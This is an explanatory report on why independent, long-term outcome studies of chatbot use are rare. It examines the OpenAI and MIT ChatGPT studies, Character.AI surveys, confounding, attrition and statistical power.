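# Independent studies of how chatbots affect their users: why they are rare and how to enable them

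## What an outcome study is, and how few there are

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce fluent text from very large collections of writing. Some are general-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Others, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer companions or characters to talk to. More than one billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data in which 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for mental health advice.

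Finding out whether chatbot use leaves people better or worse off requires an outcome study. Such a study measures what happens to people, for instance to their loneliness, symptoms of depression or relationships. A study that looks only at what the chatbot says is not an outcome study, even if the conversation is about suicide. An outcome study is longitudinal if it measures the same people at two or more points in time. It is independent if the company whose chatbot is being studied does not control the design, data, analysis or publication.

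### Benchmarks, usage figures and one-session experiments

Much of the evidence in public debate comes from other kinds of research, such as benchmarks, which are sets of test cases with a scoring scheme. OpenAI built MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released it on 23 September 2026. It scores a model's replies in realistic mental health conversations. Three weeks earlier, Transluce, an AI research organisation, had published an evaluation that simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases such as roleplay about suicide. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, uses a language model to judge 48,540 simulated conversations. Despite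 the title, it scores the behaviour of ten models and does not measure anyone who used them.

These tests are useful because a company can run one on every new model before release, which no study of people could match, and a model that coaches someone in self-harm needs fixing whatever the long-term data turn out to be. But they don't measure how a reply affects the person who reads it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 of 29 articles on mental health support tested chatbots on written scenarios, and notes that a user may simply ignore a bad answer. Test conversations also usually start from nothing, whereas a real user has an account, a history and a chatbot that adapts to both. The review concludes that "harmful impact has not been quantified".

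A usage statistic counts people, messages or topics. Hopkins and colleagues repeat one of the best known, OpenAI's report that in a given week more than 1.2 million ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. This figure doesn't show how many of them were in the same state before they started using ChatGPT, or how they were a month later. Opinion surveys have the same limit. For Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, YouGov surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI for emotional or social purposes. It found that 67% had turned to AI for health and lifestyle advice, but it questioned them only once, in May 2026, so the results cannot show whether the advice helped or harmed them.

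One-session experiments come closer to being outcome studies because they measure people. Researchers typically assign participants at random to different chatbots, let them talk, and question them at the end. Such experiments have shown that an opinionated AI assistant can shift what people write and think. But *Understanding Opportunities and Risks of Synthetic Relationships* (2024) describes these studies as snapshots, and adds that the AI is often so conspicuous that participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to see and behave accordingly. Researchers also cannot tell from a single session whether an effect will fade within days or build up over a year of conversations.

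### What a complete study needs

A complete outcome study needs a record of each person's exposure, meaning which chatbot and version they used, how much, and for what. Users can estimate this from memory, but chat logs, which store the text and times of their conversations, are a better source.

An outcome study also needs to record which version of the chatbot people used. Companies change the model, its instructions or its features while keeping the product's name, so six months of "using ChatGPT" can mean using several different products. A model in a laboratory set-up also differs from the deployed chatbot, which is the product the public uses, with its memory, interface and safety layers. Transluce obtained privileged access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how the programming interfaces that most evaluators test differ from the consumer apps. *How AI Companionship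 Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed companion users over weeks, which few studies had done, but the participants talked to a bot set up for the study.

A validated outcome measure is a questionnaire or test that researchers have checked against other evidence of what it is supposed to measure. One example is the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) cites a study of adolescents whose average score fell by 3.3 points with a therapy chatbot. That change, which a clinician can interpret, moved the group from "moderate" to "mild", while the control group stayed in its category. Measures of dependence on AI are much less well validated. Diel and colleagues found that researchers had mostly adapted them from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, or written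 their own, and that nobody had checked them against clinical assessments. Some don't separate emotional attachment from ordinary reliance on a useful tool. This makes it hard to know how much to worry about a survey of 1,000 users that classed 76% of them as lightly to moderately dependent.

Researchers can avoid questionnaires by inferring outcomes from what people write, but the results can be hard to interpret. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares Reddit posts over time, using statistical matching to find similar users. It reports that after people started using AI companions, their posts contained more language about loneliness and suicidal ideation, but also more expression of emotion and more attention to other people. Those users may have felt worse, or they may have become more willing to write about feelings they already had, and their posts alone can't show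 which.

The study must also last long enough. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who brings up signs of poor mental health ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may reflect curiosity about the topic, while about the same amount of text spread over ten weekly conversations may reflect a decline in the person's mental health. But long studies lose participants, a problem called attrition. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, kept 439 of its original 1,182 participants. If the people who leave are doing worse than the people who stay, the results will make users seem better off than they are.

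### Why a comparison group matters

Finally, an outcome study needs a comparison group because of confounding. Confounding happens when a third factor affects both who uses the chatbot and how they fare, so that the two appear linked even if neither causes the other.

Suppose that 100 people in a group of 200 are lonely. Lonely people have more reason to try a chatbot, so 60 of them use one, compared with 20 of the others. Even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone, a survey would show that 60 of the 80 users (75%) are lonely, compared with 40 of the 120 non-users (33%). It would be wrong to conclude from this that the chatbot makes people lonely.

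There is decent evidence that distress leads some people to use chatbots. In a study of Danish high school students that Diel and colleagues review, those who used chatbots for social support were lonelier than the rest, and loneliness and low mood were among the things that prompted them to start a conversation. Another study in the review surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression in the first survey predicted dependence on chatbots in the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. This is about the strongest evidence a two-wave survey can provide, and it suggests that much of the correlation exists because distress leads to use. It doesn't rule out harm to some users, or harm that takes longer to appear. A meta-analysis of 21 papers in the same review found that loneliness and chatbot use were related in both directions.

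Measuring people twice avoids the mistake in the imaginary example above, where nobody's loneliness changes, but it can still mislead. People may take up a companion chatbot the week after a break-up, when they are at their lowest and likely to recover anyway, and researchers could then mistake their recovery for an effect of the chatbot. The strongest remedy is random assignment, where chance decides who gets the chatbot, but it protects only the comparison that the researchers randomised. In a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people, loneliness was linked to how much time participants chose to spend using the chatbot, which the researchers had not randomised. When randomisation is impractical, researchers can look for a natural experiment, which is a change they did not arrange, such as a product update that reached some users before others.

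### Five questions about independence

Whether a study is independent rarely has a yes-or-no answer. It helps to ask five separate questions.

What the public learns from a study depends partly on who controls its funding, design, data, analysis and publication. A sponsor can decline to fund a study that might produce uncomfortable results, and outsiders will never know it was proposed. The designer chooses which outcome to measure and for how long, and a four-week study cannot find a harm that takes six months to appear. A company that supplies an extract of its logs decides what to include, and the researcher may be unable to check what is missing. The analyst usually has several defensible ways to handle dropouts, heavy users and background differences, and they can give different answers. If the company can veto or delay a paper, the published studies will make its product look better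 than the full set would.

The answers can differ within one project, as they do for Transluce's evaluation. Transluce carried out the work and calls it independent. But OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised insights into how real users talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, which made the simulated users more realistic, and three companies granted special access to their systems. The companies could have refused this help, and the evaluation would have been worse without it. Depending on them to this extent seems reasonable, provided that readers know about it.

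*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, an exploratory study by Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, followed people for five weeks, which puts it ahead of most of the field. But Microsoft researchers helped to run it, and Microsoft sells a chatbot. Company involvement doesn't make a finding false, but someone with no stake should be able to repeat the work. Hopkins and colleagues describe the developers' published safety research as "uneven, largely developer-led, and only partially transparent", and call for independent longitudinal studies large enough to detect effects on loneliness, socialising, dependence and judgement.

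### Counting the studies

In *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions*, Pi and Hunter (2026) reviewed the long-term research on companion chatbots such as Replika and found 17 longitudinal studies. Most of the 17 papers describe their own work as "longitudinal", but none defines the term. The usual design compares measurements taken before and after, and few of the studies track how behaviour or wellbeing changed during the study. Two measurements can show that people ended up lonelier than they began, but not whether loneliness rose steadily or jumped in the first week and then levelled off. Those two patterns would call for different responses.

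*Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, July 2026), an audit with a narrower search, found even less. It ran seven queries on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication. The queries covered emotional support, empathetic dialogue, mental health chatbots and AI companions from 2019 to 2026. The audit kept 228 of the 275 papers returned, drew a random sample of 91 spread across the years, and classified each by its title and abstract. None of the 91 contained a longitudinal evaluation. Of the 60 that built or tested a system, 57 aimed to relieve the user's distress in the moment, and only one considered risks such as dependency or what happens when the service ends.

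The audit found no longitudinal evaluations, but it could have missed some. It covered arXiv, where computer scientists post, while much of the work on people appears in psychology and medical journals. Abstracts also leave things out. And if five of the 228 papers did contain a longitudinal evaluation, a random draw of 91 would still miss all five about one time in thirteen. A handful of such studies could therefore exist on arXiv, and Hwang and colleagues' paper is one. The audit does show that the people who build these systems almost never check on their users later.

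The medical literature has the same gap. Diel and colleagues searched five databases and kept 119 of 3,137 articles, all on possible mental health harms. The largest group, 36 articles, dealt with emotional dependence on chatbots and related problems. Nineteen of these were correlational studies at a single point in time, one was longitudinal, and one was an experiment. On "AI psychosis", the idea that chatbots can feed delusions, they found seven articles, six of them purely conceptual. The review excluded work on benefits by design, and the raters agreed only moderately on which articles belonged, so the exact numbers could change, but the imbalance is large enough that it would remain.

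The evidence on chatbots built as therapy is stronger, since developers and clinicians have tested them in trials for years, but the follow-up is short. Tieu and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier reviews covering 107 separate studies. Their tally lists 146 study durations because it counts some studies more than once. Of these, 58 were between two and four weeks and only 13 were three months or more, and some of those 13 may be duplicates. One of the reviews, a meta-analysis of 32 studies, found a small short-term improvement in depression and no statistically significant long-term effect. That could mean the benefit fades, or that there were too few long trials to detect a lasting one. These results also carry over poorly to ChatGPT or Character.AI. Most therapy bots deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment, and many follow fixed rules or choose from prepared replies, whereas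 users can talk to a general-purpose chatbot about almost anything for as long as they like.

### What is rare and what is not

Mitchell and colleagues compare the three main ways of gathering long-term evidence. One is the controlled trial, in which researchers can vary one feature at a time, such as how much the chatbot flatters the user, and pair the chat logs with questionnaires at fixed intervals. The trials they list mostly ran for three or four weeks, though one ran for twelve. People drop out, and those who remain know that someone is recording them, which may change what they say.

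Field studies look at ordinary use. They can cover far more people and topics than laboratory studies, and they capture behaviour that no one would stage in a laboratory. But it is hard to separate the chatbot's effect from everything else going on in a person's life, and the data is mostly held by the companies. Collections of publicly shared conversations are growing, as are schemes in which users donate their own chats, but these can only be used to study outcomes if they are paired with a measure of how the users are doing.

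The third method replaces people with simulated users, which are language models that play a person with a given background and problem. It costs little and exposes nobody to harm, so it suits dangerous scenarios like a chatbot encouraging a delusion. However, the simulated lives become unrealistic over long stretches, and a simulator cannot reveal a kind of harm that is absent from its training data. Researchers can therefore use this method only to generate hypotheses about how chatbots affect people.

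Three of this comparison's five authors give Google addresses, and Google makes Gemini. Their statement that private companies own the vast majority of naturally occurring long-term chat data, and that the public cannot study it, is more credible because it comes from inside one of those companies. But as part of their remedy, they propose building measures of users' wellbeing into the training and monitoring of models. Developers are the ones in a position to do that, and they would be judging their own effect on their customers unless outsiders could check the results.

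Researchers have surveyed chatbot users, and some have gone back to the same people. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that the link between companionship and wellbeing depends on how people use the chatbot and on their social lives offline. There have also been trials with hundreds of participants, though most were short, and companies have enormous collections of logs. But hardly any studies by outside researchers connect the real logs of a deployed chatbot to validated measures of how its users are doing, with a fair comparison group, over many months. Outside researchers can send out the questionnaires themselves, but to get the logs they need the agreement of the company or of each user.

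## The OpenAI and MIT studies of ChatGPT users

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of people's emotional use of ChatGPT. For the first, OpenAI analysed conversations on its own platform and surveyed some of the users. For the second, the two organisations jointly ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks.

When the two studies were done, ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users, less than half of today's number, and OpenAI has changed its models since. The studies are still useful because they show what outside researchers gain from partnering with the company and what they still cannot access.

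### How OpenAI analysed conversations without reading them

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied "affective use", meaning use for emotional reasons such as support or company. They concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation in real time, because they expected speech to draw out more emotion than typing. Anyone who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest senders of voice messages on any day of the study was counted as a "power user" from then until it ended. The control group was a random sample of people who used voice mode, so neither group represents the many people who only type.

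OpenAI's researchers used a language model to answer a fixed list of questions about the conversations, then analysed the answers without anyone reading the conversations themselves. Each question, together with its instructions, is a classifier, and there were 25 of them in two tiers. The first five checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. If one of these was positive, the model also answered related questions from the other 20, such as whether the chatbot had called the user "honey" or "sweetie", or whether the user had claimed that it was easier to talk to the chatbot than to friends. If all the first-tier answers relevant to a second-tier question were negative, the software skipped that question and recorded a "no". This saved a lot of computing, since most conversations have little emotional content, but if the first five questions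 missed a conversation, the software recorded a "no" for the other 20 as well.

The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples, and they acknowledge that it can misclassify individual conversations. They treat the results as a description of broad patterns, which is reasonable as long as the errors are spread evenly between the groups. But errors may be more common among heavy users, who tend to have longer conversations. In the trial data, the model classified one message at a time, and a single flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, it will wrongly flag about 10% of harmless ten-message conversations and 63% of harmless hundred-message ones.

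Phang and colleagues tested for this by rescoring the trial conversations. The new score was the chance that a fixed number of messages, drawn at random from the conversation, would include at least one positive. This makes long and short conversations more comparable. The heaviest users' scores fell somewhat, but the overall pattern held. On the platform, the model judged each conversation as a whole, so the problem there would take a different form.

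### Three, four or forty million

Reported sizes for the platform study range from 3 million to 40 million. Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million classifications on over 3 million conversations, or roughly 12 questions per conversation. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint post by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, refers to "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which is almost certainly the number of classifications, rounded up. In an earlier version of the paper on OpenAI's website, Phang and colleagues give 4 million in the abstract but "over 3 million" in the body. The later abstract also has 3 million, so the 4 million looks like a slip.

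In mid-November 2024, OpenAI used a pop-up survey on the ChatGPT website to ask users how they felt. It received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users, and linked answers to conversations only for the power users. After it dropped everyone who held less than 80% of their conversations in English, about 400 people were left. This part of the study comes closest to connecting chat logs with people's feelings, but it is smaller than the trial.

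The survey had other weaknesses. It was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones. Its questions were mainly about what people thought of ChatGPT, such as whether they considered it a friend or would be upset if its voice changed. It went out only once and included no validated measure of loneliness or depression, so the platform study is not an outcome study by the definition used in the rest of this field.

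The study found that emotional use was concentrated in a small share of users. Among some 6,000 English-speaking power users, most rarely or never triggered a typical classifier for emotional use. The top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Those who called ChatGPT a friend also showed more affection towards it and sought more support from it. A study that only averages over all users could miss large changes in a few per cent of them.

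OpenAI also followed power users for up to three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a given classifier. Most lines were flat or sloped down, and some sloped up. Phang and colleagues point out that people were already heavy users when they joined the group, which may have biased these trends. The researchers also knew too little about users' lives to tell whether a rising line reflected the chatbot's behaviour or an outside event such as a divorce.

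Outsiders could see even less. The classification process kept no conversation text for the study, so nobody can go back and read the conversations behind a surprising result. This protected users' privacy, and I don't think privacy was just a pretext.

But it means readers must largely trust that the classifiers are accurate on real conversations. OpenAI did publish the wording of the classifiers, so other researchers can run them on conversations they obtain elsewhere.

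### The trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the full account of the second study. The researchers found participants through CloudResearch, an online recruitment service, and paid them $100 for finishing. Each person received a ChatGPT account set up for the study and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with no upper limit.

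Each participant used one of three randomly assigned modes: text, an "engaging" voice or a "neutral" voice. The voices differed only in a short paragraph of added instructions. The engaging voice was instructed to be lively, express feelings and reflect the user's emotions, and the neutral voice to be formal and keep its distance. Participants were also randomly assigned one of three conversation types, which made nine groups in total: a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on a treasured memory; a daily practical prompt, such as learning to budget; or a free choice of topic.

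The four outcomes were loneliness, social contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which covers signs of addiction such as withdrawal and loss of control. The researchers used a published questionnaire for each. They measured loneliness and social contact at the start and end of the trial, but first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so they would have missed a jump in either during the first few days.

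In the abstract of their October 2025 revision, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned mode or conversation type, even though the conversations differed between groups.

The first results, in March, had seemed more striking. Phang and colleagues reported that people with either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people with text, once the analysis controlled for how long they had used the chatbot. But people chose how long to use it after they were randomly assigned a mode. If the engaging voice kept almost everyone talking for ten minutes, while only very lonely people typed for that long, comparing ten-minute users of each would mean comparing ordinary people with very lonely ones. The voice would look beneficial even if it did nothing. Comparing the assigned groups without controlling for usage avoids this problem, so that is the comparison to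 rely on.

When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. In a separate set of about 400,000 platform conversations, most classifiers came back positive three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. Anyone with only those data might have concluded that voice makes people emotional, but the likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

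The trial had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks and also socialised less, but it is impossible to tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change. The time of year, the daily questionnaires or having a small paid task to do might also have mattered. The nine groups did not differ, but this is equally compatible with ChatGPT helping everyone a little, harming everyone a little or doing nothing. Phang and colleagues say that if they ran the trial again, they would add a comparison group without AI, among other changes.

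Attrition was also high. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 61% did not finish or did not meet the criteria for completion, which included answering all the main surveys and holding at least ten conversations in the assigned mode. The smallest group still had 99 people, so no condition lost far more participants than the others. But people who quit because they disliked how the chatbot affected them would be missing from every group.

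### Why the link with heavy use is not proof of harm

Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This result drew attention, but the researchers had not randomised how much people used ChatGPT. The correlation between time spent using it and change in social contact over the month was −0.217, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Differences in use therefore account for about 5% (the square of the correlation) of the variation in how people's social contact changed.

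Time with the chatbot may have replaced time with friends. Or people whose friends were away that month may have had more time for the chatbot. Or something else, such as losing a job or a spell of depression, might have led people both to use the chatbot more and to see their friends less.

Heavy users had slightly less social contact at the start (the correlation between initial contact and later use was −0.09), but this does not fully explain the finding. People who started with little contact tended to gain some, as expected when unusually low scores return towards the average, whereas heavy users tended to lose some. The finding is a good reason for another study, though events during the month may have affected both use and social life. To rule this out, researchers would need to randomise the amount of use, for example by capping some people's time. Use also varied little in this trial,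 since most participants did little more than the required five minutes.

Some of the press coverage treated the link as an effect. A list on MIT Media Lab's website includes Vice's headline "People Who Use ChatGPT Too Much Are Becoming Emotionally Addicted to It", alongside more careful ones that mention only "links". Gizmodo's headline, "Lonely People Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots, Research Finds", also sounds causal, although the article notes that the people who felt lonelier after heavy use had mostly been lonely before. The joint post by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI warns that these correlations are not causal, but it also uses causal language when it refers to people who "experience negative effects from chatbot use".

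### What a trial of this size can detect

How much weight can "no significant effects" bear? A simplified calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose researchers compare two groups of *n* people each, use the customary 5% threshold for significance, want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's "power"), and make no adjustment for where people started. The smallest difference they can reliably detect is then about

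(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations, a standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. With 109 people in each group, the answer is about 0.38. A harm of that size would leave the average person in the worse group worse off than about 65% of the other group, which is a lot for a month of short conversations.

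The figure of 0.38 applies to comparisons between two of the nine groups, such as engaging voice with personal prompts against text with practical ones. It is too high for the trial's main comparisons, which were among the three modes and among the three conversation types. Those comparisons have about 327 people in each group, which lowers the detectable difference to 0.22. Adjusting for people's starting scores would lower it further, to about 0.13 if scores at the start and end correlate at 0.8, for instance. The trial therefore had a fair chance of finding a moderate average effect of voice or of personal conversation.

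Harm to a small minority is much harder to detect. If 5% of users got worse by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 6,300 people per group under the same assumptions.

Rare events, such as a psychiatric emergency, need far larger numbers. Suppose that such an event normally happens to 1 person in 1,000 each year, and that using a chatbot raises this to 1.5. The number needed in each group is roughly

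(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0015 × 0.9985] / 0.0005²

which comes to about 78,000 people, all followed for a year. Even then, the researchers would be comparing about 78 cases with 118. If only 39% of participants stayed to the end, as in the trial, they would have to recruit about 200,000 per group. In a study of 981 people lasting 28 days, the expected number of such events at the normal rate is less than 0.1, so it would most likely see none at all.

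An increase of this size could still matter enormously. If it applied to a billion users, it would mean 500,000 additional cases a year.

### Who controlled what

The two studies differ on the five questions about independence. OpenAI's researchers carried out the platform analysis, and the data stayed with the company even though MIT's name was also on the paper. MIT's researchers advised on the survey questions. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had "turned over" almost 40 million interactions to MIT, but this conflicts with Phang and colleagues' account of who did what.

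The trial was more collaborative, with OpenAI and MIT designing and running it together. They obtained joint approval from an ethics board and registered their questions in advance, which makes it harder to change the questions after seeing the results. Participants explicitly consented to the analysis of their individual data, so the researchers could study the text and audio of 31,857 conversations alongside the questionnaires. Seven of the trial paper's eleven authors were from MIT and four were from OpenAI.

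OpenAI supplied specially configured accounts, and payments to the 981 people who finished the trial would have come to about $98,000. Phang and colleagues list who did which part of the work, but not who paid for it or whether OpenAI or MIT could have delayed or stopped publication. Readers could judge the trial's independence better from those two facts than from the list of authors.

### Is partnership a good form of access?

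Unlike most research on chatbots, the trial linked a commercial chatbot's logs to established questionnaires for hundreds of people over several weeks. Outside researchers could have asked participants for their chats, but they could not have changed the personality of ChatGPT's voice inside the product or compared the trial with some 400,000 ordinary conversations. That comparison showed how misleading the difference between voice and text on the platform was.

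Partnering with a company can also give researchers enough participants to detect rare harms. Two groups of 78,000 people would cost over $15 million in payments alone at the trial's rate of $100 per person, but they would have made up only 0.04% of ChatGPT's weekly users in early 2025. OpenAI also put its name to the unfavorable finding that its heaviest users in the trial fared worst, which is some evidence against the suspicion that company partnerships produce only favorable results.

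The collaboration is limited evidence because OpenAI could choose its partner and decide what to make available. Another university that doubts the platform results has no right to the same data. Researchers who hope to work with OpenAI again also have a reason to avoid questions the company would dislike, even if nobody asks them to. Meta's partnership with academics around the 2020 US election raised similar problems.

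The choice of participants also left gaps. Both studies excluded people who reported being under 18, and Phang and colleagues did not study vulnerable users directly. Researchers have sound ethical reasons to be cautious with both groups, but these are also the people the public worries about most.

Partnership with the company seems best suited to questions where the company wants a true answer as much as everyone else does, such as which of two voices is less likely to make people dependent. It is a weaker way to find out whether the product as a whole does harm, because the company has the most to lose from the answer and can decide whether anyone gets to study the question.

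### What followed

The two papers appeared without peer review. The MIT Media Lab's project page, *How AI Chatbots Affect Our Social and Emotional Wellbeing*, lists the trial under 2025 with no journal. OpenAI has since published more statistics about its users and funded some outside research.

Unlike the trial, another study compared chatbot users with people who did not use a chatbot. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), first-year university students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a short daily journal entry. Texting the chatbot did not bring the same benefits as texting a fellow student. This design makes the chatbot's effects much clearer, but Sam was built for the study, and ChatGPT may affect people differently.

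The same laboratory also followed more than 2,000 people for a year, questioning them every three months. 404 Media reports that people who used chatbots more also tended to be lonelier. Hedrih (2026) writes in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the results suggest loneliness leads people to use chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. The study lasted thirteen times as long as the OpenAI and MIT trial, but the researchers had to rely on participants' reports of their own use.

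## Studies done without the company's help

Researchers who have no agreement with a chatbot company can ask its users to answer questionnaires, try out a chatbot for a few weeks or hand over copies of their conversations. These studies don't need the company's approval, but most need each user's consent. What researchers can learn therefore depends on who agrees, what they agree to, and how they differ from the people who refuse.

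### Asking Character.AI users for their chats

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon universities, surveyed 1,131 adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also gave the researchers chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages. The team first posted the paper, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, as *The Rise of AI Companions*.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants had to live in the United States, speak English as a first language, and have used Character.AI for more than a month and chatted with at least three characters. They were paid $4 for the ten-minute survey and another $20 if they shared their chats. The funders included the US National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation, and Character.AI had no evident role. This study does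 better on the five questions about independence than either of the OpenAI and MIT studies.

The chats showed more companionship use than participants' stated reasons for using Character.AI suggested. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason, but 51.0% described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who shared chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. About 80% of the shared sessions involved seeking emotional or social support, and 68% involved romantic roleplay. Some of this is fiction written for fun. Still, researchers who relied only on the question about main reasons would have put many companionship users in the comparison group.

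The researchers measured wellbeing with six questions from a published questionnaire, the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, covering life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. People who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher wellbeing, although the intensity scale counts feelings such as pride in using chatbots as well as time spent. Among people with similar intensity, those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, apparently by about half a point on a seven-point scale. When the researchers measured companionship from the chats instead, it was still associated with lower wellbeing, but intensity was no longer associated with higher wellbeing.

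Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, as saying that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The study can't establish this because the researchers questioned participants only once. Participants with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship, so many of them may have been unhappy before they started. The logs are a far better record of how people used the chatbot, but researchers can't tell from them how it affected those people.

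### The same platform a year later

Several of the same researchers ran the two-wave survey mentioned earlier, *Living with AI Companions*, which kept 439 of its 1,182 participants. The researchers repeated the six wellbeing questions and tracked three kinds of engagement: how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how readily they confided in them.

People who were deeply engaged at the start tended to be deeply engaged a year later. Early engagement had no significant direct link with later wellbeing once the analysis adjusted for initial wellbeing and later engagement. It did have a tiny indirect link, because later engagement went with lower wellbeing. Through this link, someone whose initial engagement was one standard deviation above average would end up about 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing.

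A further analysis found that those who were more engaged with chatbots at follow-up spent less time with people in person, and that those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The paper's subtitle presents this as a sequence in which AI companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction". But all three measures come from the same follow-up survey. The first survey did not ask about time with people, so nobody knows whether it fell. As in the OpenAI and MIT trial, a spell of depression could explain the whole pattern.

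The researchers tested whether the timing mattered by simulating people's chatbot use at points between the two surveys. The association with wellbeing stayed negative throughout, but it weakened as the simulated figure gave more weight to the first survey. One would expect this if much of the link reflects how people were living at the time of the follow-up.

### How dropout can change a result

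Only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that these people got worse by an average of 0.1 standard deviations. If the missing 63% improved by just 0.06, the average change for everyone would be

0.37 × (−0.1) + 0.63 × 0.06 ≈ 0

An improvement of 0.06 among the missing people would be too small for anyone to notice, but it would cancel out the harm measured among those who returned, because the missing people outnumber them. If the missing people instead got worse by 0.3, the true average change would be about −0.23, more than twice the measured harm.

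The dropout is less alarming than its size suggests, because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific by the time of the follow-up and the researchers could not contact them. Of the roughly 478 people they could still reach, 439 (92%) took part. Prolific's rules protect participants' anonymity, and the researchers had collected no identifying information that would have let them find people another way. A company, by contrast, can usually contact anyone who still has an account. Anonymity probably made people more willing to answer honestly, but it also meant that the study lost most of its sample.

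The 439 people who returned for the second survey had started with lower wellbeing than the full group of 1,182, used the chatbots less intensively and were more often single. This makes the raw averages misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 for the full group in the first survey and 4.41 for those who returned in the second, but at least part of that drop comes from the change in who was surveyed.

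To deal with this, the researchers used a Heckman correction, a statistical method for samples that people select themselves into. They first used what they knew at the start to estimate each person's chance of returning. They then converted that chance into the inverse Mills ratio, which is higher for people who returned despite a low estimated chance. It is about 1.4 for someone who had a 20% chance of returning and 0.35 for someone who had an 80% chance. They included this ratio in the equations that predict wellbeing. Someone who returns despite a low estimated chance probably has some unmeasured reason for doing so. If such reasons also affect wellbeing, the ratio should account for their influence.

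The correction works best if some factor affects whether people return but has no separate effect on their wellbeing. The number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific may be such a factor, since regular users are easier to find again. It is imperfect, because people who spend hours on paid surveys may be short of money or company. The correction also cannot show what happened to the other 743 people after the first survey. If some of them became miserable and stopped using Prolific, their first answers might contain no sign of it.

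### Surveys and trials that need no logs

A general survey can include people who don't use chatbots, which gives it a comparison group. Folk and Dunn (2026) did this in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the year-long study mentioned in the previous section. Hedrih reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys, spaced about four months apart, and that 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used a chatbot for social purposes, such as asking for life advice or looking for company.

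The results depend on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, isolation predicted more chatbot use four months later, and more chatbot use predicted greater isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected again went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

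Only the answers to the single question suggest that chatbots make people lonelier. Neither result is conclusive, because the single question may pick up passing moods, while a broad and stable measure may be slow to register a real change. The analyses were also exploratory, and Folk and Dunn warn against strong conclusions.

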